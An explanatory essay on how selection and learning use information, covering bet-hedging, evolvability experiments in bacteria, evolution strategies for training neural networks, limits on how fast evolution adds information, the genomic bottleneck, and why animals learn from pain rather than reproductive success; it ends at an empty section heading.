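Growth over a run of years depends on how much reproduction varies as well as on its average, as in Brandon's example of the organism with one or three offspring. Suppose one type leaves 2.0 offspring per individual in good years and 0.4 in bad ones, the years alternate, and a rival type always leaves 1.0. The variable type has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.2, but over two years each individual leaves an average of only 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 descendants. Its average growth per year is the geometric mean, √0.8 or about 0.89, which is below the rival's 1.0. If the two types start in equal numbers, the variable type makes up 67% of the population after the first good year, 44% after the first bad one, and less than 10% after 20 years.

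A third type that leaves 1.5 offspring in good years and 0.8 in bad ones has an arithmetic mean of only 1.15, but its geometric mean is 1.10, and it outgrows the other two in the long run. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Some desert plants do it by producing seeds that don't all germinate in the same wet year, which slows population growth in good years but saves the plants from extinction in a drought.

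The geometric mean matters here because a bad year affects every carrier at once. If each year were good for half the carriers and bad for the other half, the variable type would average 1.2 offspring per individual every year and would win.

Rare disasters are harder for selection to act on. Suppose a variant leaves 5% more offspring than its rival for 99 generations and then, in a severe drought, only a thousandth as many. Over the hundred generations it does much worse, because its numbers relative to the rival's rise by a factor of 125 and then fall by a factor of 1,000. But if the two types start out equally common, the hardier rival makes up less than 1% of the population by generation 99. In a population of 100 animals that is less than one animal, so the rival has probably died out before the drought that would have favoured it.

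### Selection for evolvability

Types can also differ in evolvability, the capacity to produce fitter descendants through new mutations. A mutation that raises evolvability may spread because of the mutations that later arise alongside it. Wagner (2022) calls this second-order selection and describes it as weaker than selection on a mutation's direct effects.

*Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (Woods, Barrick and colleagues, 2011) reports a clear case of such selection in a laboratory population that had evolved for more than 50,000 generations. Woods and colleagues revived bacteria frozen at generation 500 and compared two strains whose descendants later took over with two whose descendants died out. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers, and would have gone extinct within about 350 generations if that gap had stayed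 the same.

To test whether the winners had just been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each of the four strains and let them evolve separately for 883 generations. The winners' first successful mutations raised fitness by only 1.8 percentage points more than the losers' did, which still left the winners about 4.5% behind. By the end, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1% fitter than the losers' descendants, although not all of them won their contests.

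Genetic tests explained part of the difference. Six of the 20 populations descended from winners had acquired mutations in the gene *spoT*, and none of the 20 descended from losers had. When the researchers inserted a *spoT* mutation, it greatly helped a winning strain but barely helped a losing one. The losers carried an earlier mutation that had helped them immediately but cancelled the benefit of the *spoT* mutation. Both groups had accumulated new mutations at about the same rate.

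*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* points out that the experiment measured fitness over a single day, or about seven generations, at the beginning and again at the end, not how many descendants each strain would leave over hundreds of generations in competition. The distinction matters because the strains evolved separately in the repeats, so no rival could eliminate the winners before they caught up. In the original population, the winners had to survive long enough for their advantage to appear. Asexual reproduction helped by keeping their early mutations together with the later ones that depended on them.

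In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) set up conditions that favoured evolvability much more strongly. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has one form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of its broth, and another that makes no cellulose. In each of four populations, eight lineages had to switch back and forth between the forms by mutation. If a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, it went extinct and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving one.

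One population lasted for 80 switches, over 720 days of growth. Its successful lineage had evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA in a regulatory gene. Copying errors added or removed repeats, which turned the gene on and off, and the mutation rate at that spot rose about 10,000-fold. The share of lineages that went extinct at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. Two other populations evolved mutation rates at least 300 times higher across the whole genome, and the fourth died out.

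A follow-up test shows why delayed consequences mattered. The researchers founded 32 lineages from one strain with a single extra repeat and gave them just 24 hours for each switch. Most made the first switch by losing the repeat, while others gained repeats, and both changes produced the form needed at that point. All the lineages that had lost the repeat failed at the next switch, but those that had gained repeats survived, and their descendants carried eight extra copies on average by the end.

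*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* takes the experiment as proof that evolvability can evolve as a trait in its own right. That seems correct for these bacteria, but the researchers imposed the extinctions themselves, and they call the conditions contrived and probably uncommon in nature. They suggest that disease-causing bacteria may face something similar, because each new host's immune system presents much the same challenges. Many such bacteria do have error-prone repeats of this kind.

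### Evolutionary suicide

A variant can also spread through a population and drive it to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Suppose some members of a plant-eating species start eating seedlings rather than mature plants. At first they get more food than their rivals and leave more offspring. As they become common, fewer seedlings survive, and eventually the whole population runs short of food.

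A simplified model shows why selection fails to prevent this. Let *p* be the fraction of animals that eat seedlings. Each animal that eats mature plants leaves 1.2 − 0.5*p* offspring, and each seedling-eater leaves 10% more than that. When seedling-eaters are rare, the population grows by about 20% per generation. When all the animals eat seedlings, each leaves 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 offspring, and a population of a million falls below one animal in about 53 generations. The damage to the food supply never slows the spread of seedling-eaters because it reduces both types' reproduction by the same proportion, leaving the seedling-eaters' 10% advantage unchanged.

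In a real population, the plants might recover as the animals became fewer, and the species might survive at a lower density. Theorists have built many models in which adaptation drives a species extinct, but it is hard to show that adaptation caused a particular extinction in the wild, where disease, climate and predators may all have contributed. If several populations live apart, those without seedling-eaters may outlast the others and recolonise the empty ground. This selection between populations is usually much slower than selection within them.

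### Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies

AI researchers also have to choose a time horizon when they train a system. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high ones. Engineers often multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps later by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is slightly less than one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. This resembles Fisher's e<sup>−*ra*</sup>, except that the engineer chooses γ, whereas population growth determines *r*. The algorithm also has to estimate how much each action contributed to later rewards, a problem that animals face too when they learn from delayed rewards.

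Evolution strategies avoid that estimate by scoring whole episodes. The engineer makes many copies of a neural network and adds small random changes to each copy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each copy then plays a complete game or finishes a complete task and gets a single score. If θ is the current set of parameters, the next set is

θ′ = θ + α · (1/*n*) Σ *z<sub>i</sub>*ε<sub>*i*</sub>,

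where ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the random change to copy *i*, *z<sub>i</sub>* is its score relative to the other copies, *n* is the number of copies, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has one parameter, equal to 5, and two copies try 5.1 and 4.9. If the first scores above average (*z* = 1) and the second below (*z* = −1), the average of *z*ε is 0.1. With α = 0.5, the parameter moves to 5.05. The calculation is the same whether the useful action came at the start of the episode or at the end.

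*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2017 by Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI, revived interest in a method from the 1960s by applying it to Atari games and simulated robots. Like natural selection, the method scores a whole life, but the engineer decides when an episode ends, and nothing afterwards affects the score. It also averages all the copies into a single parent for the next round, so two strains can't compete for hundreds of generations until the one with more potential overtakes the other, as happened with the *E. coli* strains.

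Most researchers doubted that evolution strategies could work on networks as large as language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of the method to adjust all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. *ESSAM* (2026) applies a variant to mathematical reasoning, combining evolution strategies with a technique that looks for parameter settings whose close neighbours also score well.

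Whole-episode scores are useful when success depends on how several outputs fit together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models to judge whether they know the answer to a question. The judgement and the answer must be scored together, because a model that says it doesn't know should also fail when it tries to answer. The paper therefore uses evolution strategies, which it compares to the way evolution tests "patterns of life" rather than single movements. Evolution strategies differ less from reinforcement learning in language models than in games, because engineers often give a language model one reward for a complete answer. Reinforcement learning still has to turn that reward into a change in the probability of each word or word fragment, while an evolution strategy changes the model's parameters directly.

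## How much can selection learn from who reproduces?

Evolution strategies reduce an episode to one score, and natural selection does much the same with a whole life. Suppose a rat finds plenty of grain, escapes an owl, catches an infection, builds a dry nest and raises six pups. Only the six pups affect gene frequencies. The effect would be the same if the rat had found less grain, avoided the infection and still raised six. Nothing in the next generation records which of the rat's actions helped, did harm or made no difference.

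Averaging over many lives recovers some of the lost detail. Suppose an allele makes rats warier of owls and raises their average number of surviving offspring by 1%, from 2 to 2.02. Luck makes that number vary widely between rats. If its variance is 2, an observer would have to count the offspring of about 40,000 carriers and 40,000 non-carriers before the difference reached twice its standard error. No rat could make that comparison from its own experience, but over enough generations an allele can pass through that many bodies. Sexual reproduction helps by combining the allele with many different sets of other genes, whose effects then tend to cancel out.

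But averaging also removes whatever differs from one life to the next. The shed where one rat found grain may be empty next year, and rats in the next valley could never reach it, so no allele for visiting that shed could spread. A new poison affects gene frequencies only after it has killed some animals and spared others that differ genetically.

Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, simulated agents that did better the more closely their string of binary digits matched one set by the environment. "Darwinian" agents kept the string they inherited. "Baldwinian" agents could improve theirs by learning but passed on the inherited version, while "Lamarckian" agents passed on what they had learned. When the environment changed quickly, the Darwinian agents did worst and the Lamarckian ones best. When it changed slowly, the order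 reversed, because learning used resources and brought little benefit.

### Genetic drift and effective population size

In a finite population, luck in who breeds never cancels out completely. Biologists measure the strength of genetic drift by the effective population size, *N*<sub>e</sub>. This is the number of animals that would produce the same amount of drift in an idealised population where every adult has the same chance of breeding. It is usually smaller than the number of animals alive, partly because some leave far more offspring than others. Population crashes also reduce it, because the long-run value is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation. Nine generations of 10,000 animals and one of 100 give an effective size of about 917.

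In a species with two copies of each gene, drift typically moves an allele's frequency *p* by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/2*N*<sub>e</sub>) in a generation. An advantage of *s* per copy moves it by about *sp*(1 − *p*). If *N*<sub>e</sub> is 10,000 and *p* is one half, drift moves the frequency about 0.35 percentage points up or down. An advantage of 0.00005, which is 1/(2*N*<sub>e</sub>), adds only 0.00125 points. Selection moves the frequency in the same direction every generation, so its total effect would match drift's after about 80,000 generations. But drift alone would eliminate one of the two variants after about 28,000 generations on average.

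The effect of selection increases gradually around this threshold. A single new copy of an allele with no advantage has a 1 in 20,000 chance of eventually spreading through this population. With *s* = 0.000005, a tenth of 1/(2*N*<sub>e</sub>), the chance is only about 10% higher, so selection has almost no influence on the outcome. With *s* = 0.00005, it is 2.3 times the neutral chance. With *s* = 0.01, it is about 2%, or 400 times the neutral chance, but about 98 out of 100 such mutations still disappear.

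Small populations also lose the genetic variation that selection depends on. In a large evolution experiment, *Genomic variation predicts adaptive evolutionary responses better than population bottleneck history* found that populations that had shrunk severely had less genetic variation, responded less to selection and were more likely to go extinct.

### Worden's speed limit

Several researchers have tried to measure, in bits, the information that selection adds. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. In 1995, Robert Worden derived a limit on how quickly a species can gain information, and he restated and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022).

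He measures "genetic information in the phenotype", meaning how narrowly a species' traits are specified across its population. If one species is half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed, and another is all blue-eyed, the second has one bit more. If body weight has a standard deviation of 10 kg in one species and 5 kg in another, the second has one bit more because its range is half as wide. The measure compares populations and is not defined for a single animal. It differs greatly from the raw capacity of DNA, which is about two bits per base pair.

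Under Worden's limit, this information grows in the long run by less than about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, where *N* is the average number of offspring per mating pair. In a stable population, two of the *N* offspring go on to breed. With four offspring per pair, half die or fail to breed, and removing half the possibilities gives one bit. With 16 offspring, the limit is three bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example when he brought Worden's argument to AI researchers in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*.

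All of a species' traits have to share this total. Suppose eye colour breeds true, each pair has four young, and every brown-eyed animal dies before breeding while every blue-eyed one survives. The population gains its one bit in a single generation, but no deaths are left for selection to improve other traits. In practice many deaths are accidents, so the gain is much smaller. Worden imagines a new sense organ that requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%, about one animal in 16 has the right traits for a given stage by chance. The descendants of these animals take about 130 generations to become half the population. All ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the time needed for useful mutations to appear.

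The derivation allows for sexual reproduction and for finite populations made up of partly separate groups. It assumes that an animal's genotype determines its probability of having offspring, regardless of how fit its rivals are. Worden concedes that the mathematics isn't rigorous, but expects any complications he missed to be small. The limit applies only to long-run averages. For example, moles that had lost their eyes through a single genetic switch could regain these complex organs within a few generations if the rest of the genetic instructions had survived.

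Worden reasons that if brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, their design contains at most about 10 million bits. Human brains have been expanding for only about two million years, so he argues that at most a few per cent of their design is new.

### Why other estimates are higher

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a much higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives.

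With 10,000 sites set at random, individuals average 5,000 good sites with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genes, which restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection adds almost 40 more. Under MacKay's rule, the gain per generation is proportional to √*G*, where *G* is the number of sites. Worden calculates that this rule would allow humans up to 10,000 bits per generation. Without recombination, offspring closely resemble their parents and the population soon depends on new mutations. MacKay found a gain of roughly one bit per generation in that case.

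Worden objects that the benefits of good sites don't simply add up. If a cell needs a chain of enzymes to release energy, one broken enzyme can make the others useless, so fitness is closer to a product than a sum. He also complains that MacKay counts "good" sites without defining information in a way an observer could measure.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give a more general definition. They measure, in bits, how much the probability distribution of evolutionary outcomes with selection differs from the distribution without it. If selection guarantees a particular nucleotide at each of *n* sites, the genome contains 2*n* bits, because each site has four possibilities. If selection makes one nucleotide a little more likely, the site contains a fraction of a bit. They apply the measure to gene frequencies across the population,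 to individual genotypes and to phenotypes, each of which contains at most as much information as the one before.

This definition partly reconciles Worden with MacKay. When MacKay's population moves from 5,000 good sites to 5,040, each site's probability of being good rises from 50% to 50.4%, and the change is worth only about half a bit. Later rounds are worth more. Once three quarters of the sites are good, another round adds about 35 good sites, which are worth about 55 bits if the population is large and its genes recombine freely. MacKay's count therefore exaggerates the early gains, but the gain per round in his model eventually exceeds Worden's one bit. Worden's examples also use a narrower measure. By the standard of his weight example, a species that becomes heavier without becoming more uniform gains nothing, while Hledík and colleagues would count the shift.

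Hledík and colleagues also prove a limit of their own:

Δ*D* ≤ *kMC*

Here Δ*D* is the information gained in a generation, *M* is the population size, and *C* measures how much relative fitness varies. *C* is one bit if the fitter half of the population does all the breeding. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. This limit is roughly *M* times Worden's, but the information gained comes close to it only when selection on each gene is weak.

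A single new allele among 100 animals illustrates why weak selection is more efficient. Without selection, the allele has a 1 in 100 chance of spreading to all of them. If only its carrier breeds, the allele is certain to spread, which yields log₂(100), or 6.6, bits and uses 6.6 units of *C*. Much of that *C* makes the allele spread faster rather than making it more likely to reach every animal. Very weak selection raises the allele's chance only slightly above 1 in 100, but yields up to 100 bits per unit of *C*.

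Even very small advantages at individual sites can therefore matter when many sites affect the same trait. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where each beneficial allele had an advantage of 1%. Drift was stronger than selection at every site, and each site held only about 0.09 bits of information. Together the sites held 88 bits, enough to move the trait far outside the range that drift alone would produce.

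At this efficiency, a human-sized population could in theory gain about 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. One bit per generation is a reasonable rule of thumb when strong selection acts on a few variants, but it isn't a general limit on evolution. Worden is still right that organs whose parts only work together should evolve more slowly than MacKay's model suggests.

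### How much information a genome contains

Selection also has to preserve information against mutation. Yudkowsky argued that removing each harmful mutation requires about one death, however mild it is. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he combined this with a mutation rate of one in 100 million per base per generation and concluded that mammals could sustain at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. Biologists had made similar arguments before him. Hledík and colleagues accept such a limit when selection is strong or when organisms don't recombine their genes, but show that weak selection with recombination can preserve far more.

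A biologist might estimate how much information a genome contains by counting the sites where mutations tend to reduce fitness. In humans, at least 7% of the 700-megabyte genome is under this kind of selection, which gives at least 49 megabytes, more than Yudkowsky's limit. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) uses a standard model of interacting genes to show that this count can be badly wrong. In the model, a bacterium starts with a random genome of five million bases and acquires helpful mutations until no single change would improve it. If the genes act independently, about three quarters of the bases have to change, and the final genome contains a lot of information about what succeeds in that environment. If every base affects every other, evolution gets stuck after about 17 changes. Any further mutation would then be harmful, so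 the count gives ten million bits, even though selection has left almost all of the sequence unchanged.

Peck and Waxman propose measuring "reproductive information" instead. Suppose someone knows how fit every possible type of organism would be in a place, but has no theory connecting fitness with what lives there. Reproductive information is how much less uncertain they become about an organism found there once they take natural selection into account. A cactus, for example, suggests a dry environment, and a dry environment makes cacti more likely. Reproductive information measures the information in organisms, while Worden, MacKay, and Hledík and colleagues mainly study how fast it builds up. The measure therefore doesn't contradict their limits, but it does undermine attempts to test those limits by counting sites.

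### Evolution compared with a Bayesian learner

Someone using Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the latest evidence, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The rule for how a favoured variant spreads in a haploid population has the same form, with the variant's frequency in place of a hypothesis's probability and its relative fitness in place of how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence.

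*Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compares evolution with a learner designed to extract information quickly. It represents evolution with the Moran model, in which a population of fixed size changes by one birth and one death at a time. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce, and deaths are random. The population has 1,000 members, initially half type A and half type B, and type A is twice as fit. The paper treats the proportion of type A as the population's "confidence" that A is the better type.

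The Bayesian learner had to decide whether A was twice as fit as B or B twice as fit as A. At each step, it chose the mixture of types that would make the next birth and death most informative, observed them and updated its probabilities. Its confidence levelled off after about 100 steps, compared with about 10,000 for the Moran model, but varied much more between runs. The researchers speculate that slow, steady change protects a population from committing to the wrong type too soon.

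The hundredfold difference makes evolution look worse than it is. The Bayesian learner was given the only two possibilities and the exact fitness of each type under both, and it could reset the population to any mixture. The Moran population had to replace its members one at a time, so 10,000 steps amount to only about ten generations. It also had to shift its own composition towards the fitter type, which the Bayesian learner didn't have to do. Still, the experiment shows that births and deaths can contain more information than a population uses in responding to them.

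### The genomic bottleneck

What selection accumulates passes to the next generation mainly through the genome. A nematode worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, far more than it would need to store the worm's wiring diagram. A table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, or a few times that if it includes the strength of each connection. For humans, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the genome can hold around a billion bits, while listing the connections in the cortex would take a million billion or more. The human genome is therefore about a million times too small to contain a wiring diagram of the cortex.

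In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". He argued that most animal behaviour comes from brain structure encoded in the genome rather than from clever learning, so the genome must contain compressed rules for building brains. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size, but such simple rules don't explain how a spider can build a web soon after birth.

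Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues tested whether a small set of rules could specify a network that performs a complicated task without practice. Their "genome" was a small neural network that took the labels of any two neurons in a larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. In each round, the researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections, and then used the small network to generate the large network's starting connections for the next round.

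The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98% accuracy after ordinary training. A "genome" 322 times smaller produced a network that scored 94% before any training of its own. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the large network, the score was 79%, compared with 10% for guessing. On the video game BeamRider, networks compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well at the start as fully trained ones.

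Compression helped less with learning. Networks for recognising colour photographs started at 76% accuracy with 92-fold compression, but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had already reached that accuracy. Rules learned from handwritten digits slightly slowed learning about pictures of clothing. In the photograph experiment, the first layers transferred well to pictures of house numbers, but the last layers, which were more specific to the original photographs, slowed learning.

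The bottleneck also seemed to remove some odd solutions. When the researchers rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward, ordinary training often taught it to tumble on its head or slide on its back. With networks from a "genome" only 4.9 times smaller, the cheetah ran normally and adapted faster when they increased gravity by half. This is evidence that compression can favour solutions that work more widely, although it comes from one simulated body and only four training runs of each kind.

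Later work extended the idea to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that networks generated this way matched directly trained ones on two tasks, and that their connections were much more compressible. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) grew networks from a compact genome and reported an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over random wiring, but did not compare growth with other methods of compression.

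These experiments show that a small genome can specify a capable network, but not that natural selection could find that genome. Shuvaev and colleagues adjusted the connections by gradient descent, which calculates how to change each one to reduce errors, and then copied what the large network had learned back into the "genome". They acknowledge that this resembles Lamarckian inheritance and is biologically unrealistic. Natural selection would have had to find the same rules from births and deaths alone.

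A genome can contain rules for building a brain and leave the animal to learn local facts. When a young rat first explores outside the nest, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, begin to fire when the rat is in particular places. The tendency to form this kind of map is innate, but each rat has to learn where things are, and its map changes when it enters a new environment.

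## Why does an animal learn from pain and not from its reproductive success?

A young rat exploring outside its nest has to learn which places are dangerous, so it needs some measure of how well things are going. Natural selection depends on how many descendants the rat leaves, but that number comes too late to teach it what to avoid. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To have a reason to avoid stubbing its toe, the child would need to connect the stubbed toe with slightly worse odds of having children two decades later.

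### One life is too small a sample

Suppose that frequent toe-stubbing reduces a child's expected number of offspring by 0.01%, from 2 to 1.9998. The number a person actually has depends heavily on luck. If it follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of chance events, with a mean of 2, about 14% of people have no offspring and about 5% have five or more.

An observer could look for the effect by comparing people who have the habit with people who don't. Each group would need

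*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people, where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring and *d* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so σ² is 2. With *d* = 0.0002, each group needs about 780 million people.

A child could not learn to avoid stubbing its toes by counting its offspring, because the count would come too late to be useful. It would also have to separate the effect of stubbed toes from the effects of everything else it had done. The child has only one life, and detecting even a habit that halved the expected number of offspring, from 2 to 1, would take about 24 lives with the habit and 24 without it.

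Natural selection can still act on an effect this small, because many animals carry the same allele over many generations. A selective advantage of 0.0001 begins to outweigh genetic drift once the effective population size exceeds 5,000.

Instead of counting, the child could try to reason that wounds become infected, that infections can kill, and that the dead have no more children. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this would take a great deal of computation, especially since the child would have to do the same for eating, cooperating and everything else that affects reproduction. Early humans also lacked the necessary facts, because nothing they could see or feel revealed the existence of genes. A child that simply dislikes pain avoids this work and can use its brain to plan how to stay unhurt. This works well only if the link between avoiding pain and reproducing is fairly stable.

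### From tissue damage to pain

When a child stubs a toe on a table leg, the pressure activates nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to stimuli strong enough to damage tissue. They send electrical impulses to the spinal cord, which can trigger a reflex that pulls the foot away before the child feels anything. The impulses also reach the brain, which produces the unpleasant feeling. This takes a second or two, whereas the child would have to wait twenty years or more to learn how successfully it had reproduced.

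Faults in a single gene can prevent pain. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. Each had two faulty copies of *SCN9A*, the gene for a channel that lets sodium into nociceptors and probably helps to start their impulses. In cultured cells, the normal channel produced a current more than a hundred times the background level, while the three faulty versions produced no current detectable above the background. The children could feel touch, tickling and pressure. When a doctor pressed a thumbnail hard into their fingertips, they felt it but did not find it unpleasant.

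An animal's own body produces all its reward signals. When a child bumps into a table leg, for example, the child's nervous system produces the pain. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that engineers' usual description of reward, as something a learner receives from its environment, is therefore misleading for animals.

### Learning from prediction errors

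Pain makes an animal pull away, and it is more useful because it also changes what the animal does next time. Singh and colleagues distinguish primary rewards, which evolution has built in because they are relevant to reproduction, from secondary rewards, which an animal learns to value because they predict primary ones. In this scheme, pain is a negative primary reward, and a smell that has often come before pain becomes a negative secondary reward.

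Temporal-difference learning is a mathematical account of how such predictions form. The learner gives each situation a value, *V*, which is its estimate of the reward still to come. As it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates a prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(current)

Here *r* is the reward the learner has just received and γ is the discount on later rewards. The learner then adds αδ to the value of the situation it has left, where α sets how fast it learns.

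Suppose a rat runs through a tunnel to a bramble, where a thorn pricks it. The pain counts as a reward of −10, the values of the tunnel and the bramble both start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 1.

| Visit | Error on reaching the bramble | New value of the tunnel | Error when pricked | New value of the bramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | −5 | −2.5 | −5 | −7.5 |
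| 3 | −5 | −5 | −2.5 | −8.75 |

On the first visit, the rat learns only that the bramble is bad. On the second, it expects harm as soon as it sees the bramble, so the tunnel loses value too. With more visits, both values approach −10 and the thorn no longer surprises the rat, although a rat with another way home would avoid the tunnel long before then. The rat has learned to respond early to a danger without using any information about its offspring.

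Some primary rewards have no obvious connection with the body's needs. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Most of the evidence suggests that this curiosity is built in. Early psychologists suggested instead that animals value exploration only because it has led to food in the past. Secondary rewards lose their appeal when food stops following them, but according to Singh and colleagues, exploration keeps its appeal, and children explore too soon after birth to have learned to connect it with food.

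### The evidence on dopamine

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found signals resembling δ in the brains of monkeys. Neurons that release dopamine fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons responded to the light and no longer to the juice. If the juice did not arrive, their firing dipped at the time it was due.

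Such recordings show only a correlation, but later experiments changed the dopamine signal directly. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward, because there is no prediction error. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons as an expected sugar reward arrived. The rats then learned about the new cue, as expected if the extra dopamine acted as a prediction error.

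Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine signals. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported recordings from mice that they thought temporal-difference learning could not explain. They proposed that dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to its likely causes. Other researchers replied that temporal-difference learning fits such results if the model also represents the time between trials.

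Many dopamine neurons fire less when an animal is hurt, as prediction-error theory predicts, but some fire more. In 2018 William Menegas and colleagues found that mice have dopamine neurons that respond to threats and connect to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Mice without these neurons were worse at learning to avoid threats. In 2004 Ben Seymour and colleagues found that activity in the human striatum followed the temporal-difference error as volunteers learned which images came before a painful shock. The evidence that brains learn from prediction errors is strong, but the idea that dopamine provides a single error signal for everything good and bad is too simple.

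### What animals are prepared to learn

Food poisoning is harder to learn from than the prick of a thorn, because the illness may not begin until hours after the meal. By then a rat has visited many places and heard many sounds. If it blamed whatever happened just before the nausea, it would usually be wrong.

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a flashing light and a clicking noise when they drank. The researchers then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the sweet taste but still drank plain water with the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided the plain water with the light and noise but still drank the sweet water. Both groups had experienced the same taste, light and noise, but the rats connected illness with the taste and shocks with the light and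 noise.

Rats can learn to avoid a taste when illness begins several hours after the meal, but they learn to press a lever for food much more slowly if the food arrives even half a minute late. Their nervous systems therefore allow longer delays for some kinds of learning than for others, and the long delay for tastes suits the time poisons take to act.

Species also differ in which cues they learn to avoid after illness, in ways that fit how they feed. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail water that was both blue and sour, then made them ill. The rats avoided sour water afterwards, while the quail, which find their food by sight, avoided blue water more strongly than sour water. Common vampire bats eat only fresh blood, which is rarely poisonous. In 2003 John Ratcliffe and colleagues found that these bats didn't learn to avoid a new flavour that came before illness,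 although three other bat species did.

Comparisons between species can't prove that selection caused the differences, but Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens produced a similar bias in fruit flies in 2014. They varied how reliably a bitter chemical was paired with an odour or a colour. After 40 generations, flies from populations where only odour had been reliable were better at learning about odours and worse at learning about colours. Selection had changed what the flies could easily learn, but each fly still had to learn which odour to avoid.

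This kind of learning can go wrong. Cancer patients sometimes come to dislike food they ate shortly before chemotherapy, even though they know the drugs made them sick.

### People born unable to feel pain

If pain is a good proxy for fitness, people who never feel it should do worse than others. A ten-year-old boy first led Cox and colleagues to the condition. He performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died by the age of 14 after jumping off the roof of a house.

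The six children in the main study had all bitten and injured their lips or tongues before about age four, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. The damage accumulates, and according to GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, almost all older people with the condition have damaged joints, most often in the ankles, hips and lower back.

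*Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a larger set of cases, 181 patients with a related disorder in which people also can't sweat. Of these patients, 75% had injured themselves and 64% had broken bones or deformed joints. But 75% also had an intellectual disability, which may have made it harder to learn about danger. *Silent Suffering* (2026), a report on one affected family, adds that the missing nerve fibres normally help to maintain bone, so some of the fractures might have happened even if the patients had felt pain. The Pakistani children are better evidence of what pain does, because they had normal intelligence and could sweat.

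The evidence on survival is much weaker. Cox and colleagues heard of no increase in early deaths in the three families, but the affected members they examined were all 14 or younger. MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain* says that repeated injuries often reduce life expectancy. GeneReviews notes that few affected men are over 20 and links this to fights, extreme sports and other risks they take because nothing hurts. None of these sources gives a death rate, and one would be hard to calculate because the United Kingdom has fewer than 30 known cases.

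Women who cannot feel pain can become pregnant and have children normally, but people today have antibiotics, surgery and doctors who know what to look for. A hunter-gatherer with an unnoticed broken leg or bone infection would probably have been in much greater danger, and that situation is more relevant to why pain evolved.

### Knowledge as a substitute for pain

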